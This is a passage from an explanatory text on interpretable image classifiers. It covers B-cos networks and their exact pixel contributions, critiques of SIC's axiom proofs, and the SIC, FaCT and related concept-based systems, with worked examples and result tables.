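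| (3, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 3 and 0 | 3 |

The contributions add up to the output in every row, but each effective weight is right only for its own input. Applying (0.6, 0) to the input (4, 3) would give 2.4 instead of 3.2. The explanation is therefore local, even though the trained weight (1, 0) never changes.

Every layer of a deep B-cos network has such a matrix of effective weights, and multiplying these matrices together gives a single matrix for the whole network. A pixel's contribution to a logit is the sum of its color values, each multiplied by the matching entry in that matrix.

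The cosine also affects what the network learns. A unit's output can't exceed the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only when the weight and the input point the same way. With $B = 2$, a weight at 60 degrees to its input produces a quarter of the maximum output, compared with half for an ordinary weighted sum. Training rewards high logits for the correct class, so it turns the weights towards patterns typical of that class. When Böhle and colleagues displayed the effective weights for a class as colors, the resulting images often looked like the object itself, whereas the effective weights of ReLU networks are usually hard to interpret.

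### A contribution of zero from a feature that matters

For the input (3, 4), the second feature contributes 0, yet setting it to 0 raises the output from 1.8 to 3. Its weight is zero, so it adds nothing to the sum, but it turns the input away from the weight vector and lowers the cosine between them from 1 to 0.6. The effective weight includes this reduction but does not show which feature caused it.

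The effective weights also fail to predict the effects of small input changes. Raising the second feature from 4 to 4.1 lowers the output to about 1.77, although that feature's effective weight is 0. In a ReLU network without biases, unlike in a B-cos network, the effective weights correctly predict the effects of small changes as long as no unit switches on or off.

*SIC* proves in its appendix that B-cos contributions satisfy six axioms, including completeness and sensitivity. Wolf and colleagues hold the effective matrix fixed throughout the proofs because, they argue, it is constant while one explains a single input. The proofs don't name a baseline, but since the contributions add up to the whole output, the implied baseline is an all-zero input, for which the output is zero.

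Completeness follows, but holding the matrix fixed doesn't work for proving axioms that compare inputs or networks. To prove sensitivity, Wolf and colleagues change one feature and assume that the other contributions stay the same. Between (3, 4) and (3, 0), only the second feature changes, yet the first feature's contribution goes from 1.8 to 3 and the second's stays at 0. Sensitivity therefore fails for the baseline (3, 0). It does hold for the all-zero baseline, because when an input differs from that baseline in one feature, only that feature can contribute to the output.

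Another axiom requires two networks with identical outputs to have identical contributions. The proof assumes that identical outputs imply identical effective weights. But the input-dependent weights $(x_2, 0)$ and $(0, x_1)$ both give $x_1x_2$ for every input, although the first attributes the whole product to $x_1$ and the second to $x_2$. This counterexample refutes that step of the proof, but the axiom might still hold for actual B-cos networks.

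A black pixel with color values (0, 0, 0) could never contribute anything, so B-cos networks describe each pixel by its red, green and blue values $r$, $g$ and $b$ together with $1-r$, $1-g$ and $1-b$. Black becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and can contribute. No color has six zeros, so the implied baseline, an input of all zeros, isn't a possible photograph. A contribution of 3 from the water therefore doesn't mean that the logit would fall by 3 if the water were black or replaced by sand.

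Wolf and colleagues used FunnyBirds, the drawings of birds with removable parts, to test how well the contributions matched the effects of removing single parts. B-cos scored 0.69 and BagNet 0.76, where 1 is best. The scores may be below 1 partly because the scoring doesn't correct for the size of each part.

### Accuracy and localisation

B-cos networks usually lose a little accuracy. The table shows results by Böhle and colleagues on ImageNet. The last column gives the share of positive contributions that fell in the correct cell in the photo-grid test described earlier. The convolutional networks were tested on 3 × 3 grids, where an even spread would score 11%. The vision transformers, which exchange information between patches through attention, were tested on 2 × 2 grids, where an even spread would score 25%.

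| Network | B-cos accuracy | Difference from standard network (points) | Share in correct cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | −0.2 | 90.2% |
| ResNet-152, longer training | 80.2% | −2.1 | 85.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, longer training | 77.5% | −5.0 | 69.6% |
| Smallest vision transformer | 60.0% | −10.3 | 69.8% |
| Largest vision transformer with added convolutions | 77.8% | −0.1 | 87.3% |

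How much accuracy is lost depends on the network's design. Large transformers lost almost none, while small ones lost a lot. Böhle and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt did badly because its developers had carefully tuned the training procedure for the standard version. For convolutional networks with ordinary-length training, the gap mostly disappeared when the standard networks also had no biases, so removing biases probably causes much of the loss. The first B-cos networks also took up to 60% longer to train and run.

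Localisation was much better with B-cos contributions than with post-hoc methods. On the convolutional B-cos networks trained for the ordinary length of time, the contributions scored 86% to 93%, while Integrated Gradients scored 42% to 63% on the same networks and at most 27% on standard ones.

The contributions add up exactly for any value of $B$, including 1, but in tests on small images localisation improved as $B$ rose, so those scores do not measure exactness. A higher $B$ changes the network so that its evidence is more concentrated, which makes the maps easier to read. It also lowers accuracy, which fell from 93.8% at $B = 1.25$ to 92.4% at $B = 2.5$.

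*DAVE* (2026) provides further evidence that localisation and exactness are separate properties. This attribution method for vision transformers averages over altered copies of the image. On B-cos transformers, it localised the evidence better than the networks' own exact contributions did.

### Exact maps that are hard to use

Some B-cos networks produced maps that highlighted the image border, whatever the photograph showed. These maps were correct, because the networks had learned to use the border, which is always present, as a substitute for the missing bias terms. The border raised the logits of all classes, and features of the object then lowered the logits of the wrong ones.

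Subtracting the average contribution over all classes made the object visible again, because the border had the same effect on every class. Böhle and colleagues preferred to change the training targets, so that training put less pressure on the network to produce strongly negative logits for wrong classes. With this change, the maps focused on the object.

*Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) addresses a similar problem in B-cos maps of X-rays, which contained artifacts from aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a network reduces an image's resolution too crudely. Adding smoothing steps to the network made the maps clearer, and they matched diseased regions better than Grad-CAM's maps did. When a map shows exactly what each input contributes to the output, its artifacts come from the network's computation, so removing them from the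 map without changing the network would make the explanation less faithful.

In transformers, the contributions of the image alone don't quite add up to the logit, because part of it comes from a learned code for each patch's position that is added to the input. Attention fits the scheme only because the explanation treats the attention weights as part of the effective matrix. A patch that influenced the logit only by changing how much attention other patches received would therefore get a contribution of zero, as the second feature did in the worked example.

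### Converting networks that are already trained

Training a B-cos network from scratch takes a lot of compute, and many developers already have a trained classifier. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) convert an existing network by removing its biases, replacing its weighted sums with B-cos units that start from the old weights, and training it further. This takes much less compute than training from scratch. They also convert CLIP, an image-and-text network.

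Converting a classifier produces a new network with different weights, and the contributions explain that network's decisions. A bank that converts its classifier can explain later decisions exactly, but the contributions don't account for decisions the original network made.

In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) converted language models such as BERT into B-cos networks while training them to classify texts. With $B = 1.5$, accuracy fell by about 1% on news topics and hate speech and by 4.21% on film reviews. They then hid between 10% and 90% of the words, starting with those that had the highest scores, and averaged the resulting drops in the predicted class's probability.

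| Explanation | News topics | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contributions, B-cos BERT | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |
| Best post-hoc method, B-cos BERT | 58.0 | 70.1 | 44.9 |
| Best post-hoc method, standard BERT | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |

The comparison within B-cos BERT is more informative, because hiding words may affect the two networks differently. The built-in contributions still did best, though their lead over LIME was only five or six points on two of the three tasks.

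Others have extended the design to networks that generate images (*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, 2025) and to networks that classify graphs. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also used B-cos sums to calculate the exact concept contributions in their own network.

Changing the network may not always be necessary. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) reports that standard trained networks already have weights that align meaningfully with their inputs. But its method approximates an average of the effective weights near the input, so the input contributions don't sum exactly to the network's output.

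### One exact sum among many

Critics can object that adding up exactly is easy, since many sets of scores do so. For the input (3, 4) in the worked example, with (0, 0) as the baseline where a method needs one, the common methods give these results:

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contributions | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Gradient times input | 2.95 | −1.15 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.95 | −1.15 | 1.8 |
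| Shapley values | 2.4 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| Actual drop after removal | 1.8 | −1.2 | 1.8 (both removed) |

All four are complete. The B-cos contributions correctly predict the effect of removing feature 1 but miss the effect of feature 2. The other three at least show that feature 2 lowers the output.

Defenders of B-cos networks can reply that the network itself computes this sum of contributions. It multiplies the input by these effective weights, so nobody has to choose a baseline or estimate anything. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies the design to graphs, adds that one can rewrite a ReLU network in the same form, but that the resulting weights don't generally show which patterns the network has learned to respond to.

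The B-cos map correctly divides the logit among the input features that are multiplied by the weights. But the network sets those weights using a cosine that depends on every feature, and the map gives features no separate credit for this. It therefore shows how much each pixel contributes to the final multiplication, but not the pixel's full influence on the logit.

*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring scores to be part of the model, build the prediction directly through simple operations, and apply to features people can interpret. Single pixels hardly meet the last condition. The paper favors networks that compute new coefficients for each input and multiply them by features the user has specified. Their explanations would be easier to read, but a feature could still affect the prediction by changing another feature's coefficient.

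Exact sums do help a developer who changes the image and runs the network again. Suppose a B-cos network gives a ship photograph a logit of 7, with 4 from the hull and 3 from the water. After the developer replaces the water with sand, the logit is 3, with 2.5 from the hull and 0.5 from the sand. The two maps show that 2.5 of the 4-point drop came from the replaced area and 1.5 came through the hull, whose pixels hadn't changed.

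## Adding a faithful global explanation to exact attribution

A B-cos network divides a logit exactly among an image's pixels, but it uses a different matrix for each image. Two systems from 2025 keep these exact pixel contributions and add an explanation that stays the same across images. SIC, by Wolf and colleagues, represents each class with a few training images. FaCT, by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, gives the network a dictionary of concepts that all classes share.

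### Three training images per class

SIC classifies a photograph by comparing it with a small set of training images, called support images. The experiments used three per class. A B-cos network turns every image into a feature vector of 128 numbers, and a ReLU replaces any negative values with zero.

Wolf and colleagues have to choose the support images while the network is still changing. Within each batch, they draw them at random from each class, which pushes the network to give images of the same class similar vectors. After each pass through the training data, they use k-means to divide each class's vectors into a chosen number of groups, aiming for groups whose members lie close to their average. Because an average doesn't belong to any real photograph, they replace it with the nearest vector of a training image.

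If the ship photographs fall into views at sea, views in dry dock and close-ups, each group could supply one support image. If a logo appears in only, say, 2% of the photographs, probably no support image would show it, even if the network used it as a shortcut.

The logit of class $c$ is a bias plus the sum of three similarities:

$$\mu_c = b + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\text{sim}(f, v_i^c).$$

Here $f$ is the new image's feature vector, $v_i^c$ are the support vectors of the class, and $T$ is a fixed temperature that scales the logits. The similarity is a B-cos unit with the support vector as its weight. With $B = 2$, the similarity equals the length of $f$ times the squared cosine of the angle between $f$ and $v_i^c$.

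For example, the feature vector $f = (3, 4)$ has length 5. If the three support vectors point in the directions (3, 4), (1, 0) and (0, 1), their cosines with $f$ are 1, 0.6 and 0.8, and the similarities are 5, 1.8 and 3.2, which add up to 10. With $T = 10$ and $b = -0.5$, the logit is 0.5.

SIC turns each logit into a separate yes-or-no probability, here 62%, so one photograph can belong to several classes. It builds on an earlier method by Wang and Sabuncu. In that method the probabilities had to add up to 1, so some support image always appeared to match, whatever the input.

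The pixel contributions add up to the logit minus the bias, which is 1.0 in the example. The bias is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class scores highest.

### What the two views show

SIC's global explanation is the set of support images, each with a map of the pixels that produced its vector. For 120 dog breeds, there are 360 images to look through, which is a lot but feasible. The local explanation gives the new image's similarity to each support image of a class, together with a map of the pixels that contributed to the class's logit.

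Some of the support maps suggested that SIC had learned shortcuts. Wolf and colleagues trained it on Pascal VOC, the collection with the tagged horses, and one support map for "monitor" also highlighted a keyboard. A developer could test for this shortcut with photographs of keyboards without monitors. A support map for "person" gave high contributions to two ceiling lights, perhaps because the network had learned to look for pairs of eyes.

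But the support maps don't show why a particular photograph matched. Suppose the first number in the feature vector responds to hulls and the second to water, and a support image has the vector (3, 4). Its length is 5, of which the hull number accounts for 1.8 and the water number for 3.2, so the map mostly highlights water. A ship in dry dock with the vector (5, 0) has a similarity of 1.8 to this image, all from the hull number. A reader who sees the two images side by side may wonder why the map highlights water.

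Wolf and colleagues suggest checking where the two maps overlap. The reader still has to guess what the images have in common, as with ProtoPNet's pairs of patches, but the pixel maps are more reliable than ProtoPNet's boxes.

### Accuracy and the drawn birds

SIC was about as accurate as standard networks on two of three datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent, which for the X-rays is the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

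| Dataset and network | Standard | B-cos | SIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, ResNet-50 | 96.71 | 96.85 | 97.00 |
| Chest X-rays, DenseNet-121 | 79.78 | 78.73 | 79.13 |
| Stanford Dogs, ResNet-50 | 87.16 | 85.54 | 83.46 |

On Pascal VOC, SIC scored at least 0.29 points higher than the standard version of each of the three networks tested. It lost 0.65 points on the X-rays and 3.7 on the dogs. The B-cos layers account for 1.6 of those 3.7 points, and the comparison with support images accounts for the other 2.1. Three support images may be too few to represent a breed that differs from another only in details.

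The high accuracy figures on Pascal VOC suggest that accuracy counts every label separately. If so, the result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a classifier that predicted "absent" for all 20 object classes would be 90% accurate on a photograph containing two of them.

Wolf and colleagues also tested the explanations on FunnyBirds, the drawings of birds with removable parts. Its "completeness" score combines several tests, such as whether the parts an explanation marks as important are enough to keep the label, and does not refer to attributions adding up to the output. Background independence is high if the background hardly affects the network, so it describes the classifier more than the explanation. Contrastivity measures whether the explanation shifts to the right parts when the target is a different species. Correctness compares the explanation's ranking of the parts with the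 actual effects of removing them.

| System | Completeness | Background independence | Contrastivity | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIC | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| BagNet | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| B-cos | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

SIC scored better than plain B-cos in every column. BagNet beat SIC on contrastivity and on correctness, the column that comes closest to measuring how well an explanation predicts the effect of a change. But BagNet has no global explanation, and it was more than 20 points less accurate than SIC on the dog images.

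### Two support images that cancel out

The X-ray classifier had six support images, numbered 0 to 5. Images 0 to 2 showed lungs without opacity, a cloudy area that can indicate pneumonia, and images 3 to 5 showed lungs with it. Wolf and colleagues found image 0 odd because it provided almost no evidence in two healthy cases that the network classified correctly, but more in one that the network misclassified. Its map also covered much of the X-ray instead of a particular region.

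They then plotted the feature vectors of the training images and found images 0 and 3 almost on top of each other, although they belonged to opposite classes. They concluded that the network hadn't yet learned to separate the classes well.

Two support vectors that point in the same direction have the same similarity to any X-ray. If that similarity adds 0.4 to the "opacity" logit, it also adds 0.4 to the "no opacity" logit, so the difference between the two logits doesn't change. The network was in effect comparing each patient's X-ray with only the other four images, but its local explanations still listed evidence from all six.

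The problem was easy to find because there were only six images to compare. The plot used t-SNE, which can distort distances, so calculating the similarity between the two vectors directly would be safer. Wolf and colleagues did this for all the classes of a Pascal VOC network, where images of the same class were more alike than images of different classes.

In the X-ray examples shown, the maps for correctly detected opacities overlapped a good deal with boxes that medical staff had drawn. On the same collection, however, *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* reports that only about 24% of the positive contributions in a plain B-cos ResNet-50 fell inside such boxes. The contributions outside the boxes may correctly show which areas that network used, but a doctor would want to know why it used them.

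### A concept dictionary inside the network

SIC shows which training images represent a class, but people must work out what those images have in common. FaCT instead divides the logit among concepts such as "wheel". To build FaCT, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues insert a sparse autoencoder after one of the layers of a trained B-cos network, without changing the network's weights.

At each position in the layer's grid, the encoder computes the strengths of 8,192 or 16,384 concepts and keeps only the strongest, usually 16 or 32. The later layers receive the sum of those concepts' dictionary entries, weighted by strength, instead of the original activations. Unlike in CRAFT, they receive no other information about the photograph.

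The layers after the dictionary are B-cos layers, so for one photograph they amount to a single list of effective weights for each class. Their input is a sum of dictionary entries, and multiplying the whole sum by the weights gives the same result as multiplying each entry separately and then adding. Each concept therefore makes its own contribution to the logit, and these contributions add up to it exactly.

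Suppose "ball" has strength 2 and the entry (1, 0), and "jersey" has strength 1 and the entry (1, 1). Their sum, weighted by strength, is (3, 1). If the effective weights for the class "basketball" are (1, 2), the logit is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. "Ball" contributes 2 × 1 = 2, and "jersey" contributes 1 × 3 = 3.

We can divide a concept's strength among the pixels by the same reasoning. The layers before the dictionary are also B-cos layers, and the encoder takes a weighted sum of their output. The ReLU and the selection of the strongest concepts only multiply each strength by 1 or 0. The strength of 2 for "ball" is therefore a sum of pixel contributions.

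This works only because the encoder has no bias. With a bias of 0.5, a quarter of the ball's strength would come from the bias instead of the pixels. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues can therefore draw each concept's map directly on the photograph, whereas CRAFT stretches a coarse grid to fit. The method also divides a later concept's strength among earlier concepts. In one network, an early "curve" concept provided 2.9% of the strength of a later "wheel" concept.

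Removing "ball" also changes the effective weights, as in any B-cos sum, so the logit may fall by more or less than 2. A concept that narrowly misses selection contributes nothing, even if it would have been selected had a competing concept been slightly weaker.

The dictionary reduces accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, FaCT scored less than 3 points below the same B-cos network without the dictionary, in every architecture and at every layer in the main comparison. It took less than 0.2 milliseconds longer per image.

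### Measuring whether a concept is consistent

Knowing a concept's exact contribution is of little use if the concept stands for wheels in one photograph and flowers in the next. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measure how consistent a concept is across images with the C²-score. An older approach compares concepts with object parts that people have outlined, but it fails for a concept such as "ship mast" if nobody outlined masts.

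The C²-score relies on DINOv2, a separate image network that learned without labels. DINOv2 describes every pixel by a list of numbers, and similar things usually get similar lists. For each photograph $I$ that strongly activates a concept, the method averages these lists over the pixels, weighting each pixel by its contribution to the concept. The result, $e_I$, describes what the concept responded to in that photograph. The concept's consistency is the weighted sum

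$$\sum_{I \ne J} s_I\, s_J \cos(e_I, e_J),$$

where $s_I$ is the concept's strength in photograph $I$, scaled so that the strengths add up to 1. The final score is the average over all concepts, minus the consistency of a "concept" that highlights random regions.

In the last block of a ResNet-50, the channels of an ordinary B-cos network scored 0.09 and FaCT's concepts scored 0.37. In a late block of a DenseNet, the score rose from 0.11 to 0.39. On bird photographs, it rose from 0.32 to 0.58 in the last block, and accuracy fell by less than 1%.

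Comparisons with CRAFT need more care because CRAFT finds separate concepts for each class. Random regions in photographs of one class resemble one another, with an average consistency of about 0.40, compared with almost 0 for random regions across all classes. The score subtracts this baseline, so a CRAFT concept can score at most about 0.60, while a concept shared across classes can score nearly 1. The comparison with B-cos channels avoids this problem because both sets of concepts are shared.

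A high score shows that DINOv2 represents the highlighted regions similarly. The source tag on the horse photographs would probably score well. The score doesn't measure whether a concept matters to the classifier, which requires a different test.

### Deleting concepts and asking people

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts one by one for 400 photographs from 50 classes. The logit and overall accuracy both fell fastest when they used FaCT's own contributions to choose the order. However, they had to weaken one competitor, Sobol indices, which require running the network on many combinations of concepts. CRAFT normally uses 32 sampling designs, but with thousands of concepts the researchers could manage only 4, which still took more than 32,000 runs per photograph.

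The test checks the order of the contributions, not their size. If FaCT gave "ball" a contribution of 2 and deleting it lowered the logit by 4, the concept could still be ranked correctly.

At earlier layers, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions because a handful of concepts were active in every photograph and contributed to every decision. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues think these concepts represent the average activation, which the autoencoder needs to reproduce but cannot store in a bias. B-cos networks that used the image border as a substitute for a bias had a similar problem. When the researchers protected the always-active concepts from deletion, accuracy no longer collapsed, but FaCT's ranking still did best.

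An always-active concept is hard for a developer to interpret because it may account for much of the "ship" logit while adding nearly as much to the "car" logit. Comparing the two contributions would show whether the concept helps distinguish the classes.

The researchers also asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable concepts were on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person saw 46 sets of ten photographs that strongly activated a concept. Some sets included maps of the pixels that contributed to the concept. The volunteers found FaCT's concepts much more interpretable than B-cos channels in both early and late layers. The C²-score agreed fairly well with their ratings of late-layer concepts. The rank correlation was positive for all 38 people and above 0.7 for 20 of them.

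The maps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average. One reported comparison covers only concepts that had averaged 2.5 or less without maps. With ten groups of volunteers, about four people rated each version, so some of those low averages were probably due to chance and would have risen with a second group even without maps. The largest increases, such as 2.5 points for upward-facing curves, are harder to dismiss, but they are also the most likely to be partly due to chance.

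All of these ratings measure plausibility. The volunteers didn't have to predict what the network would do if a concept were missing.

### A basketball photograph labelled "volleyball"

The shared dictionary is especially useful for explaining mistakes because it describes the correct class and the predicted class in the same terms. One FaCT network labelled a photograph of basketball players "volleyball". The ordinary B-cos maps for the two classes showed where the evidence was but not why the network had confused them.

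Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found four concepts that contributed to both the "volleyball" and "basketball" logits: a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and limbs. Another concept contributed only to "volleyball", and another only to "basketball". CRAFT's explanations of the same photograph listed a floor-like concept separately for each class, without linking the two.

The shared concepts explain why both logits were high, but only differences between contributions can explain why the volleyball logit was higher. The researchers reported each contribution as a percentage of the positive contributions to its logit, which hides those differences. Suppose the positive contributions total 12 for volleyball and 9 for basketball, and "ball" provides 10% of each total. It then adds 1.2 to the volleyball logit and 0.9 to the basketball logit, a difference of 0.3 in favor of volleyball.

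The names of the concepts come from outside the network. The researchers chose the names above by looking at the pictures. They also tried an automatic method, CLIP-Dissect, which finds the English word whose CLIP matches across a set of images are most similar to the concept's activations on them. Even after they picked the best of three suggestions for each concept, the person in a sports shirt became "rugby" and the limbs became "flexible". The contributions would be the same with either set of names, so their exactness is not evidence that the names are right.

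### What stays the same from one image to the next

Both systems add something fixed, but unlike logistic regression, neither has a fixed list of what counts for each class. MonoQPM, a 2026 system from a different group, comes closer. In the network it builds on, each class has at most five features, and its logit is the sum of their activations. If two species of gull share four features, they differ only in the fifth, and a reader can see this without looking at any test photographs.

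A single feature can mix several concepts. Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, trained such a network on birds and cars and found features that responded to some of each. They split every feature into separate concepts by grouping the patterns of active ReLUs behind it, which separated the birds from the cars perfectly. But an ordinary deep network still computes the concepts, so MonoQPM lacks the exact pixel contributions of SIC and FaCT.

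| System | Same for every image | Changes with the image |
|---|---|---|
| SIC | Support images and the formula that compares them with a feature vector | Effective weights from pixels to the feature vector |
| FaCT | Dictionary entries | Effective weights from pixels to concepts and from concepts to logits |
| MonoQPM | Which concepts count for each class | How pixels activate the concepts |

SIC is global in a fairly strong sense once the feature vector is known, because anyone with the support vectors can calculate every logit from the formula. But the 128 numbers in the vector have no names, so the formula can't show whether water matters for ships.

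FaCT can identify "water" as a concept but has no single weight for it. The developer would have to collect the concept's contributions across many ship photographs and summarise them, which carries the usual risks of averaging.

Training also determines the dictionary, and runs with different sparsity settings produced dictionaries with a similarity of 0.70 to 0.76, where 1 means identical. Two developers who train FaCT on the same network may therefore end up with somewhat different lists of concepts. Critics raise a stronger form of this objection against sparse autoencoders in general.

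A list of 16,384 concepts is too long for anyone to read, but in *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) show that a much shorter list can be enough for a particular task. They start with an opaque classifier and a large dictionary, and repeatedly add the concept that best accounts for the part of the classifier's output that the current list doesn't explain. On five of six image datasets, they needed 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier that used the dictionary's active entries.

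By the C²-score, their concepts were also more consistent than those of four other concept bottlenecks in 22 of 24 comparisons. Some of the researchers come from FaCT's group, so this isn't an independent test of the score. Stammer and colleagues also point out that if the opaque classifier uses a shortcut, the short list will reproduce it.

### The network before and after the change

FaCT explains the network with the autoencoder's dictionary inserted. The autoencoder only approximates the original activations, and FaCT discards the part it fails to reproduce. FaCT's concepts therefore account for the modified network's whole logit, but the original network's logit may be different. Steerling-8B instead keeps what its concepts miss as a residual.

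*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models. It treats a model with a sparse autoencoder inserted as a "proxy" for the original.

The small loss of accuracy doesn't show how often FaCT and the original network agree. A developer who wants to use FaCT to explain the original network should therefore measure its fidelity, as with any surrogate, but doesn't need to when deploying FaCT itself.

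Another option is to separate the concepts without changing the output. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) does this by splitting one unit into several. Suppose a unit responds to dogs, violins and oceans. *DUNE* groups the images that activate it most by which units in the previous layer were responsible, which should give one group per concept. It then creates a new unit for each group and divides the old unit's incoming weights among the new units.

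If an incoming weight of 6 matters mainly for oceans, the ocean unit gets all of it. If the weight doesn't clearly matter more for one group than for the others, each of the three units gets 2. Either way the parts add up to 6, so the new units sum to the old unit's value for every input, and the rest of the network works as before. An explanation based on the new units therefore applies to the original network.

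However, the parts would also add up if every weight were split equally, and then all three new units would respond to dogs, violins and oceans, as the original unit did. Bağcı and colleagues therefore measured separately whether each new unit responds to one kind of thing. Their units did as well as or better than those from other methods in several networks, including DINOv2.
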